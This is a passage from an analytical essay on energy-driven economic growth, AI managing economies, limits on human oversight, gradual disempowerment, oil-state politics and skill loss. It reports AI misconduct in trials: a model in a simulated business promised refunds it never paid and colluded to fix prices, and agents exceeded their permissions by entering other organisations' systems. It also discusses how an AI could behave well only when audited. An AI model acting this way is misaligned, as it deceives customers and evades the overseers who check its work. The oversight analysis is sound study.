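| The Sun's full output | 3.8×10^26 W | 20 trillion times |

Cooling is difficult in orbit because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate all of it. Each satellite would have 230 square metres of radiators, according to Naked Science. If they radiated perfectly from both sides, they could shed 250 kilowatts at about 40°C, which makes the design physically plausible. This calculation ignores the heat the radiators would absorb from the Sun and the Earth. The ability of orbital data centres to compete on cost is more doubtful. Sam Altman, the head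 of OpenAI, has questioned the expense of launching and maintaining them, according to RBC-Ukraine.

Collisions may be a bigger problem. About 17,000 satellites operate today. Satellites travel at over 7 kilometres a second and their orbits cross, so SpaceX's claim that its system would fill only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometres is a poor guide to the risk. Some of the rings in its layout hold more than 11,000 satellites each, or about one every 4 kilometres. SpaceX promised to test satellites at lower altitudes before raising them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Astronomers objected because so many satellites would interfere with telescopes. The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

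### From lunar factories to a Dyson swarm

Musk wrote that his lunar plan would harness "a non-trivial percentage of the sun’s power". If SpaceX added a steady 1,000 terawatts of capacity each year, it would reach Type I in ten years but would need almost four billion years to reach 1% of the Sun's output. To get there sooner, the lunar factories would have to build more factories as well as satellites.

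Philip Metzger, a planetary physicist at the University of Central Florida, has argued for this since he worked at NASA. He told Prisco that factories on the Moon could start "a solar system-level civilization" in 20 to 70 years for about a third of NASA's budget. His 2012 paper with NASA colleagues, *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, proposes that people on Earth operate the first lunar machines by remote control. The machines would build cruder versions of themselves from lunar soil, using imported parts where necessary, and gradually make more of the parts themselves. In the cheapest version, rockets would land 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years.

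Metzger's estimate covers only starting a self-supporting industry, which is far short of Type II. It also assumes that robots can learn to do mining, refining and repair with little human help, which nobody has shown even on Earth. He admits that the plan "sounds like science fiction" and has no political mandate, although the White House held meetings about it under Obama. He thinks demand for data centres could now change the politics.

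The final stage would be a Dyson swarm, a swarm of solar collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing much of its light. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated how quickly machines could build one by taking Mercury apart. The machines start with one square kilometre of collectors. A third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet. Half the material is suitable for new collectors, which take five years to make and put in place. On these assumptions, taking the planet apart takes 31 years, and most of the material comes off in the last four.

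A rough version of the calculation shows why it is so fast. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 9,100 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors provides about 3×10^8 watts for lifting. A kilogram needs about 9 million joules to escape from Mercury, so in five years the collectors can lift about 5 million tonnes. Half of that makes more than 600 square kilometres of new collectors at 4 kilograms per square metre. The collector area therefore doubles about every six months, and six of these five-year rounds are enough to surround the Sun.

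Even if each doubling took a year, the swarm would take only 55 years to build. The result depends more on whether the equipment can copy itself. Because the model treats energy as the bottleneck, it assumes that mines, refineries and launchers can keep multiplying as fast as the collectors, in a place where daytime temperatures can melt lead.

### Reasons it may never happen

Jason Wright, an astronomer at Penn State, told Prisco that capturing all the Sun's power would take more mass than the whole asteroid belt contains. Spread around the Sun at Mercury's distance, the belt would come to under 60 grams per square metre, which is lighter than office paper. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan avoids this shortage by using Mercury, which has more than a hundred times the belt's mass, but it would destroy the planet. Wright also warned that such a project could alter the structure of the solar system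 and make the Earth less habitable.

A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would cut off our sunlight. Its owners would give up little energy by leaving a gap, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and even a permanent gap all the way around the plane of its orbit would take up less than 1% of the swarm. But the swarm would also have to release as heat nearly all the energy it captured. If it radiated evenly in every direction, the Earth would receive about as much of that heat as it now receives in sunlight. With ordinary sunlight still coming through the gap, the total would roughly double, and the oceans would not survive. The operators would have to aim their waste heat away from the Earth, and somebody would need the authority and means to make them do it.

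Other researchers doubt that a civilisation would want so much energy. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2025) compare ten scenarios for humanity a thousand years from now. Only one exceeds Type I, and in that one artificial intelligences expand through the solar system. In another, "Golden Age", people can draw on resources from Venus to Neptune with only a third more energy than humanity uses today. Yet another scenario uses a twentieth of today's energy. Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest that growth may slow to zero, or that AI may become so efficient that it can keep developing without ever more power. They also speculate that a very advanced civilisation might consume the matter of stars for energy, which would yield more than sunlight.

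The scenarios show that a society could spread through space without using vastly more energy, but not how likely that is. Haqq-Misra's team built the scenarios to be consistent and didn't assign them probabilities.

Searches for Dyson swarms around other stars have found very little. A 2024 study of 5 million stars found seven candidates, and Wright told Prisco that these may be false positives. *Kardashev's Conundrum* treats such results as a sign that Type II civilisations are unlikely to arise. The results could equally mean that there are few civilisations of any kind.

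Binder's doubt about a ban on self-copying machines also applies to a loss of interest in growth, because one group that kept copying its factories would be enough to keep energy use climbing. A civilisation could stay below Type II if nobody wanted to go further, but with self-copying machines it might need some way to stop any group that did.

### What everything else would depend on

For now, every route into space depends on launch. Naked Science gives the maximum mass of a Starmind satellite as 4 tonnes, so a million could weigh up to 4 million tonnes. Launching them would take 20,000 flights at 200 tonnes each, the figure Musk uses for Starship, SpaceX's new rocket. If the satellites lasted five years, SpaceX would need 4,000 flights a year to replace them. Musk has said that 20 to 30 Starships could fly 10,000 times a year, according to Fortune (2026). Starship is still some way from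 that rate. The Los Angeles Times reports that on a recent flight SpaceX caught the returning ship at its Texas launchpad, but the booster had exploded the day before.

A company with the only cheap heavy rocket could decide which of its competitors' satellites flew and when. Nine companies have plans for orbital data centres, according to a list cited by SpacePolicyOnline. Five are American and need FCC approval, and so far only SpaceX has it. The rocket company would have less control if rivals had their own rockets or if governments were willing to regulate launch prices.

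Room in the best orbits is also limited. Satellites that follow the line between day and night get almost continuous sunlight, so several companies want to use the same orbits. SpaceX says that it seeks no exclusive rights and that several systems of the same size could fit. Regardless of legal ownership, the first systems to arrive could still make the remaining space more dangerous to use.

Once lunar factories could make satellites and launch them electrically, their owner could expand without buying many rocket flights from Earth. Advanced chips would probably be the last parts to be made on the Moon, and until then the companies and countries that supplied them could halt the expansion by refusing to ship them. After that, the machines would need no supplies from Earth, so people on Earth would have to rely on their authority over the machines themselves.

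## How AI systems would run the economy and what people would still decide

An economy that doubled every year would require people or AI systems to make an enormous number of decisions. Running an economy mostly consists of seven tasks: forecasting, design, allocating inputs, scheduling, contracting, monitoring and enforcement. The managers of a solar panel factory, for example, forecast how many panels customers will want next year, choose a design, decide how much glass, silver and electricity to use, and schedule the machines. They also sign contracts with suppliers and customers, monitor whether everyone delivers, and enforce the contracts by withholding payment or going to court.

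Software already does some of this work. Large retailers use it to forecast demand and reorder stock, and airlines have used it for decades to plan their timetables. People have automated enforcement the least. A program can freeze an account, but human judges, bailiffs and police officers still enforce contracts. If robots replaced the bailiffs and the police, whoever commanded the robots could overrule every other decision in the economy.

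Bad work is also easier to spot in some tasks than in others. A wrong forecast shows up within a year as unsold panels or a shortage, but a design flaw might take twenty years to appear. If a monitoring system misses fraud, its reports look the same as they would if there were no fraud.

### Markets, firms and central plans

In a market of AI agents, people and firms would own programs that bought, sold and signed contracts for them. How much glass the whole economy got would depend on prices rather than on anyone's decision. People would set their agents' goals and budgets, and legislators would write the rules of trade. Decision authority would be about as concentrated as ownership of the agents. Regulators would need agents of their own, because no human inspector could follow the bargaining quickly enough to notice price-fixing.

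AI-managed firms under human boards would be closer to what exists now. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1937 that a firm is a small planned economy, where goods move from one department to another because a manager orders it. An AI chief executive could handle all seven tasks inside the firm, while human directors approved its strategy and budget and could dismiss it. But directors of large companies usually meet less than once a month, and they learn about the business mainly from the managers they supervise. They would rely on an AI manager in the same way, and would have far more decisions to cover at each meeting.

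Under central planning, one authority would use AI to decide what every factory made. People would steer the economy mainly by choosing the plan's objective. Voters could change course through that single point of control, but a small group could also use it to take over.

Real economies would probably mix the three. If one company owned every mine, refinery and launcher on the Moon, lunar industry would be a planned economy even if the company's shares traded freely on Earth.

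### Would more computing make central planning work?

Economists argued about central planning long before AI. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Ludwig von Mises reasoned that if the state owns all the machines and materials, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Planners then can't tell whether an aluminium frame for a solar panel wastes more resources than a steel one.

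The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for everything, and factory managers would choose the cheapest methods at those prices. The board would then raise the price of whatever ran short and cut the price of whatever piled up. In *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967 after his death, Lange suggested that this method was out of date, because a computer could solve the equations "in less than a second".

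He was far too optimistic about the computers of his time. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, estimated in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that the work of finding the best plan grows roughly as the number of products to the power of 3.5. The Soviet economy had 12 million products, so finding its best plan would take about 6×10^24 arithmetic steps. The fastest computer of 1967 could do about three million steps a second and would have needed some 60 billion years. El Capitan, one of today's largest supercomputers, does about 1.8×10^18 steps a second and would need about 40 days, ignoring practical problems such as memory.

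So a yearly plan for an economy of that size is now roughly within reach. But because the computing needed rises with the 3.5 power of the number of products, 500 times as much computing, matching the rise in energy use from today to Type I, would let planners handle only about six times as many products. Shortcuts would help, because most products use only a few of the others as inputs. But planners would also have to predict the behaviour of every machine that made its own decisions.

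In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that the facts a central planner needs are scattered among millions of people. One person knows that a machine stands idle half the day, and another knows that a ship has room for more cargo. Often they couldn't write down everything they know. Prices let people act on such knowledge without collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they don't know what caused the shortage. A planner with a bigger computer would still lack what these people know, so more computing power alone would not answer Hayek's objection.

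AI weakens this objection more than faster computers alone would. In a factory run by robots, much of the know-how would be data that the robots could copy and send. An aligned robot manager would also report spare capacity, which Soviet managers hid because revealing it would get their factory a higher target the next year.

Information about what people want would be harder to collect, because they discover it partly by choosing among real products at real prices, and they change their minds. This matters less in an economy that makes very little for people. An economy devoted to building more machines would therefore be the easiest kind to plan, though it would also do the least for its population. Binder's calculation of the fastest possible growth is a small central plan of this kind, with expansion as its only goal.

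Even a perfect planner would need someone to choose between those aims. Lange accepted that his planning board would make this choice by setting the rate of investment itself instead of leaving it to savers.

### Six hundred AI workers for every person

Under any of these arrangements, the number of decisions would rise with the number of machines making them. Suppose half of a civilisation's power runs AI workers, each of which does one person's job and uses 1 kilowatt. At Type I, the number of workers would be

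(0.5 × 10^16 watts) / (1,000 watts) = 5 × 10^12

or about 600 for each of the 8.3 billion people alive today. At Sagan's Type II there would be about 6 trillion per person, and at the Sun's full output about 23 trillion.

The 1 kilowatt is an assumption, but a different method gives a comparable result. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) starts from computing hardware, assuming an efficiency of 10^12 operations per joule, typical of AI hardware in 2026, and 10^16 operations a second for a human brain. A Type I civilisation that put all its power into computing could then run 10^12 "brain-equivalents", at 10 kilowatts each. Half the power would support 60 per person instead of 600.

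Sharma says his brain figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so 1 kilowatt is at the edge of his range. A real brain uses about 20 watts, and machines that used as little power would number 30,000 per person at Type I. If 1% of the Sun's output went to computing at Type II, Sharma's text gives several billion brain-equivalents per person but his table implies about 47 billion, and in either case people could not check much of the machines' work.

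The table shows the time available for people to check the AI workers' output if everyone alive, including babies, spent eight hours a day on it. It assumes that the AI workers run around the clock.

| Power use | AI workers per person at 1 kW | AI workers per person at 10 kW | Checking time per hour of AI work (at 1 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.1 | 0.1 | 17 minutes |
| Type I | 600 | 60 | 2 seconds |
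| Sagan's Type II | 6 trillion | 600 billion | 0.2 billionths of a second |
| The Sun's full output | 23 trillion | 2.3 trillion | 0.05 billionths of a second |

The top row is hypothetical, because far less than half of today's power goes to AI. Sharma's middle estimate for 2024 is about a million brain-equivalents of computing suited to AI, fewer than one for every 8,000 people. He warns that these numbers measure raw capacity, and that much of that capacity does nothing we would recognise as thinking.

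Checking has already become a constraint in software engineering. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The Decoder reports that human review of that code is now the bottleneck. Anthropic also describes a future in which 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would then direct the output of 100 to 1,000 workers, so some firms might face Type I's ratio long before their civilisation reached Type I.

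Distance would add delay. A signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so people could still steer machines there, though clumsily. Mercury, which Armstrong and Sandberg would take apart for their swarm, is 4 to 12 light-minutes from Earth, depending on the planets' positions, so a question and its answer would take 9 to 25 minutes. A machine that made one decision a second would make at least 500 while it waited. An exchange with Neptune would take about eight hours.

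Delay would also be a problem for a central AI planner. A signal would take more than six minutes to cross a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, so only nearby machines could settle urgent matters in time. Hayek thought decisions should go to the people on the spot because they knew more, and the delay would be a second reason to decide locally.

### Which powers could stay with people

People could still set goals and budgets, veto some decisions, audit a sample of the rest, and appoint or dismiss the systems in charge. For each power, we can ask whether people could handle the number of decisions, make them in time, and understand them.

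Budgets do well on all three. A legislature could set the share of power that each fleet of machines might use. It would need meters that the machines couldn't falsify, but it could measure compliance without understanding everything the machines did. It would also have to write the budget as a percentage. If it reserved a tenth of all power for people's own use but wrote the amount in watts, and the economy doubled every year, the reserve would fall to a twentieth of all power after one year and about 0.02% after nine.

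A veto works only if people can stop a decision before machines carry it out, so they would have to reserve it for the biggest projects. If they reviewed only projects that used at least a thousandth of the civilisation's power, at most a thousand could run at once, and a human committee might be able to review them all. But in a Type I civilisation, a thousandth is 10^13 watts, about half the power humanity uses today. Projects slightly below that size would go ahead without review, and a manager could avoid review of a larger project by splitting it into parts.

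Vetoes would also reduce economic output. If the whole economy waited a month for an answer, it would be about 6% smaller at every later date than without the pause. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology with people being awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. It also gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis happening ten times as fast and ending in 31 hours. AI advisers could help people understand decisions more quickly, but the paper argues that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the pace.

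Random sampling looks more promising, because its accuracy depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of decisions. If auditors check 3,000 decisions at random and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 is faulty, whether there are a million decisions or a trillion. But if five trillion AI workers each made one decision an hour, a fault rate of one in 1,000 would mean 5 billion faulty decisions every hour. To be equally confident that a disaster happened less than once in a trillion decisions, auditors would have to check about three trillion without finding one.

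Anthropic monitors its AI agents mostly with automatic systems, and by its own figures few cases reach a person. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in all. Another automatic system examines the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these cases a week reach a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people see roughly one in every one to two million.

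If Type I's five trillion AI workers produced cases for human review at the same rate, there would be about 8 billion a week, or one for every living person. People could barely keep up, and only if reviewing cases were a universal civic duty, like jury service. At the Sun's full output, each person would get almost 40 billion cases a week. The comparison is rough, because one of Anthropic's agents is not equivalent to one AI worker, but it shows that AI would have to do a growing share of the checking as the economy grew.

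People would then need to audit the AI auditors. They would have to choose the samples themselves, so that a system couldn't predict when it would be checked and behave well only then. They would also need to recognise bad decisions, which may be the hardest part. A person can confirm that a bridge is standing, but might not be able to tell whether a new chip design has a hidden flaw. Using a different company's AI for the audit would help, as long as the two systems didn't miss the same errors.

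Appointments pass the tests of volume and speed, because people could choose the systems in charge every few years. Voters already choose politicians mostly by judging results, without understanding every policy. As with the pension fund, though, the right to dismiss an AI system is useful only if there is a real alternative to it.

Setting goals also takes only a few decisions, made slowly, but people may misjudge what a goal will lead to. "Grow as fast as possible" is a clear instruction, but following it would leave people with almost nothing to consume. A more careful goal would need exceptions and trade-offs, which the machines would have to interpret trillions of times. People would probably have to revise their goals as they saw the results, so they would need audits that work.

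### How much work people have already delegated

The most detailed measure so far of how much work people delegate to AI covers AI research at one company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of this research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It rates AI's role in the research on a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

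At AL3, according to Mint, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

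At AL4, a person still chooses the problem, so the 26% is not the share of decisions that Claude makes. The scale also doesn't measure how carefully that person supervises. Someone who reads every line and someone who glances at the result could both count as AL4. Business Today notes that there is no standard method for such measurements, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to rate AI-generated work.

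OpenAI made a similar distinction in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but added that "people still set our research priorities". By their own accounts, both companies had delegated much of the work to AI while people still chose the goals.

Researchers from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, have since reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet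 make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it. Audits of a whole civilisation's industry would raise the same problem wherever the machines' methods were dangerous or commercially valuable.

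People elsewhere are delegating more too. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated. Anthropic found that its own staff intervened 3.3 times per session when using its programming tool in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they trusted the tool more or because it needed less correction. But a January 2026 report from Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

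### Shops and a minister

Writing code is only a small part of running an economy. Running a shop involves most of the seven tasks, and several trials have put AI in charge of a shop. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

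A second phase later in 2025 used newer models, better record-keeping and an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. Weeks with losses became rare. The supervisor doesn't seem to have helped much, since it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more.

The *Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom and lost more than $1,000. Reporters talked the system into giving away its stock, and when the AI chief executive tried to stop this, they used forged board documents to suspend its powers. A human board can control an AI manager only if the manager can tell the board's instructions from forgeries. This would matter even more for machines in space, where nobody could walk into the control room.

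Andon Labs also tests AI in a simulated vending-machine business called Vending-Bench. In the original version, from early 2025, the best model turned $500 into an average of about $2,200, while the one human who tried it finished with $844. But all the models sometimes failed badly. In one run, a model mistook its routine $2 daily fee for a cybercrime and tried to report it to the FBI.

A later version covers a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap. More worryingly, Opus 4.6, which was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, promised refunds it never paid and agreed with competing AI agents to fix prices. A board that looked only at profits would have missed this. Researchers found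 the cheating by reading the transcripts, but at Type I they would have two seconds to check each hour of work.

These trials were small, and the worst mistakes cost little. In 2026, AI companies disclosed more serious cases in which agents exceeded their permissions and entered other organisations' computer systems.

Albania has gone further than any company in giving AI an official position. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's website, as a minister responsible for public procurement. He said decisions on government contracts would gradually move to Diella and become free of corruption. But the presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister. When he announced the appointment, the government gave no details of how people would oversee Diella's work.

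An AI system could also choose contract winners without holding office, with a human minister signing whatever it recommended. To find out who controls Albania's contracts, a citizen would need to know who writes the criteria for judging bids, who can change Diella's software, and who can overturn its choices. The decree identifies the prime minister, but that is only part of the answer.

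## How people could keep formal authority and lose real control

Albania's prime minister is legally responsible for Diella, the country's AI minister, but people can keep a legal power long after they can no longer use it in practice. Every act of the British Parliament still needs the monarch's assent, and no monarch has refused it since 1708. No law took the power away, but monarchs needed money and Parliament controlled taxation, and over time a refusal became unthinkable.

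Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that something similar could happen to everyone. In their account, companies, governments and individuals keep replacing people with AI, usually for good reasons, until people have little influence over the economy, the state or culture. This happens without a machine rebellion or a coup. They think the loss of influence could be permanent and might even lead to human extinction. They add that nobody has a plausible plan to stop it, and that making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough.

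### Why institutions serve people now

People influence institutions by voting, owning shares and choosing what to buy. They also supply the work, taxes and military service that companies and governments depend on, so both have to treat people reasonably well. Culture has been limited in a similar way, because a way of life that stopped its followers from working and raising children would die out with them.

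If AI could do all the work, employers and governments would no longer need people's labour. A strike would cost the employer nothing. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can bring down a government, but only if the government has no robots to send instead. People could still vote and own property, but they would have much less power to defend those rights if officials or owners began to ignore them.

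Kulveit and colleagues expect anyone who holds out to lose ground to competitors. Suppose one group of investors owns 90% of all machines and spends half its output on people. Binder calculates that its output would double every 20 months. A second group owns the other 10%, reinvests almost everything and doubles its output every year. After ten years the first group would own 36% of the machines, and after twenty years 3%.

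The generous group could avoid most of this loss by spending a fixed amount on people instead of a fixed share of its output. After output had doubled six times, an amount that was once half of it would be less than 1%. Waiting for people to make decisions, however, would forgo more output as the economy grew, because the machines could have done more in the meantime. So competition seems to threaten people's role in decisions more than their standard of living.

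Losses of control in one area can also cause losses in another. When companies replace their workers with AI, the government collects less income tax and relies more on taxes from AI companies, so ministers have more reason to listen when those companies ask for fewer restrictions on automation. Voters also get more of their news and political arguments from AI systems that the same companies run, which makes them less likely to demand change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes the political end point of the argument as a state that AI governs effectively but without democratic participation.

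That paper, a critique, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress might well be interrupted, because workers who foresaw the outcome could strike or vote to halt automation while employers still needed them. But they would have to act early, while most still had jobs and AI was mainly making things cheaper.

Rights may not disappear as soon as governments stop needing people. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and Americans kept the vote. Pensioners do little paid work and don't fight, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But these groups have always lived among workers, and most workers expect to become pensioners. No country has yet had a population that its government didn't need at all.

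### An energy ministry that can't take back control

An invented example shows how delegation could become irreversible without anyone deciding that it should. An energy ministry runs its country's electricity grid with 200 engineers. Every day they plan which power stations will run the next day and how much capacity to keep in reserve.

The ministry buys an AI system to advise the engineers. For two years the engineers write their own plan and compare it with the AI's, which is nearly always cheaper. The ministry then lets the AI's plan take effect automatically unless an engineer objects within 15 minutes. At first the engineers object every week or so, but the records show that most of their objections raised costs without making the grid safer, so they sensibly learn to object less. But they have also stopped writing their own plans, so they have nothing to compare the AI's plan with.

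Meanwhile, the grid would quadruple in six years if it grew as fast as in Binder's account of an American build-out. The engineers learned their trade on the original grid, and the AI has designed much of what has been added. Millions of batteries and automated factories adjust their power use within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone in a control room to direct.

Eventually the ministry closes the old control room, which nobody has used for years. The energy minister still has the legal power to switch the AI off.

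The minister can revoke the delegation in practice only while the ministry could get a replacement working in less time than the country could manage with the AI switched off. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Stage | Can staff recognise a bad plan? | Time to replace the AI | Time the country could manage without it | Revocable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises | Yes | None, since staff have their own plan | Indefinitely | Yes |
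| Approval by default | Usually | Hours | Several days, by reusing old plans | Yes |
| Staff can no longer judge | Only after something fails | One or two days, using the old control room | Several days | Yes, but nobody knows when to do it |
| Control room closed | Only after something fails | Two years or more | Hours | No |

In practice, the ministry can no longer revoke the delegation once it has closed the control room and the last trained shift has left. The law doesn't change that day, and the minister may see only a small saving in the budget. A public debate about "handing the grid to AI" would probably come years before that, while the ministry could still change its mind, or years later, after a failure.

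The country could not wait for the ministry to train new engineers. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, even trained operators with a recovery plan needed until the next morning to restore nearly all of it.

If a rival company's AI could take over within hours, the ministry could replace the first system even after closing the control room, but it still could not run the grid without any AI.

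Keeping 200 engineers at $200,000 each would cost the ministry $40 million a year, less than 0.1% of a $50 billion national electricity bill. Competition would hardly force anyone to save that. Keeping the grid simple enough for the engineers to run would cost more, because a neighbouring country that let AI redesign its grid freely might have much cheaper power and attract the factories. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), this kind of dependence reinforces itself, because once AI sets the pace of operations, organisations need more AI to keep up.

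### What oil states show

Some governments already get most of their money without much help from their citizens. Binder points out that rulers who live off oil can ignore their people and often do, and he warns that "full automation could make every state a petrostate". Governments build schools and roads partly because educated, productive people pay more tax. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that if the money came from AI instead, as it comes from oil in a petrostate, governments would have little financial reason to invest in people.

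The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and stay undemocratic. Researchers disagree about how general it is. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to 1800, and concluded in 2011 that oil and minerals don't generally cause dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm to democracy appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies.

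If Andersen and Ross are right, oil became a political problem when governments started to receive most of the profits themselves. An AI industry with many owners, whom the government still had to tax, might therefore have a milder political effect than one the state controlled directly.

Norway is the best-known exception. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and it has saved more than $300,000 per inhabitant in a public fund. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti suggests that this head start mattered. Most of the countries they studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. That is encouraging for today's democracies, which would start from a similar position. But oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, and the country still needs nurses, teachers and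 taxpayers, so its experience can't show what would happen to a democracy that didn't need them.

Autocracies also differ in how well they provide for their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. By 2010 Oman had cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea had fallen only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. Oman's sultan fought a serious rebellion early in his reign, which gave him good reason to win people over.

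This makes the comparison more worrying, because an automated army would make rebellion much less of a threat. Oil states also still need some of their people as workers, who can go on strike, which robots would not do. In late 1978, a strike by Iranian oil workers stopped most of the country's exports and helped bring down the Shah within months.

The citizens of Qatar, where foreigners do nearly all the private-sector work, may be the closest thing today to a population that its economy doesn't need. Qataris are rich and have little say in who governs them. Their rulers still depend on their loyalty, but a ruler with machine soldiers and machine officials might not.

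A commenter on Drago and Laine's essay objected that the two countries it contrasts, Norway and Congo, differ in too many ways to show that institutions caused their different outcomes. The criticism is fair, but it applies less to studies that follow one country before and after it finds oil. The commenter also found it implausible that AI would stop improving just when it could do every job but was not yet dangerous in itself. If AI kept improving, people might have to worry about losing control to it before they had to worry about neglectful governments.

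Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money to tell whether the intelligence curse is taking hold. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If that share climbed towards the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments would depend much less on taxing people's work.

### How quickly people lose skills

The engineers in the example forget how to run the grid within a few years. The best-known evidence for such a loss of skill comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The clinics used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare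 examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

The study was observational, so something other than AI could explain the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the earlier and later patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The known differences would have opposite effects on detection. The later group had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how many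 adenomas they find.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, and considers this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The first point is weaker than it looks. The number per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, the same proportion as the main result, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Advanced adenomas are better evidence against serious harm, because doctors found them equally often before and after.

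Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no loss of skill in a newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
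|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. The experienced doctors' results after AI are compatible with anything from a rise to about 31% to a fall to about 23%, so the trial could have missed a moderate loss. Those doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, and people are unlikely to become dependent on a tool that doesn't help them.

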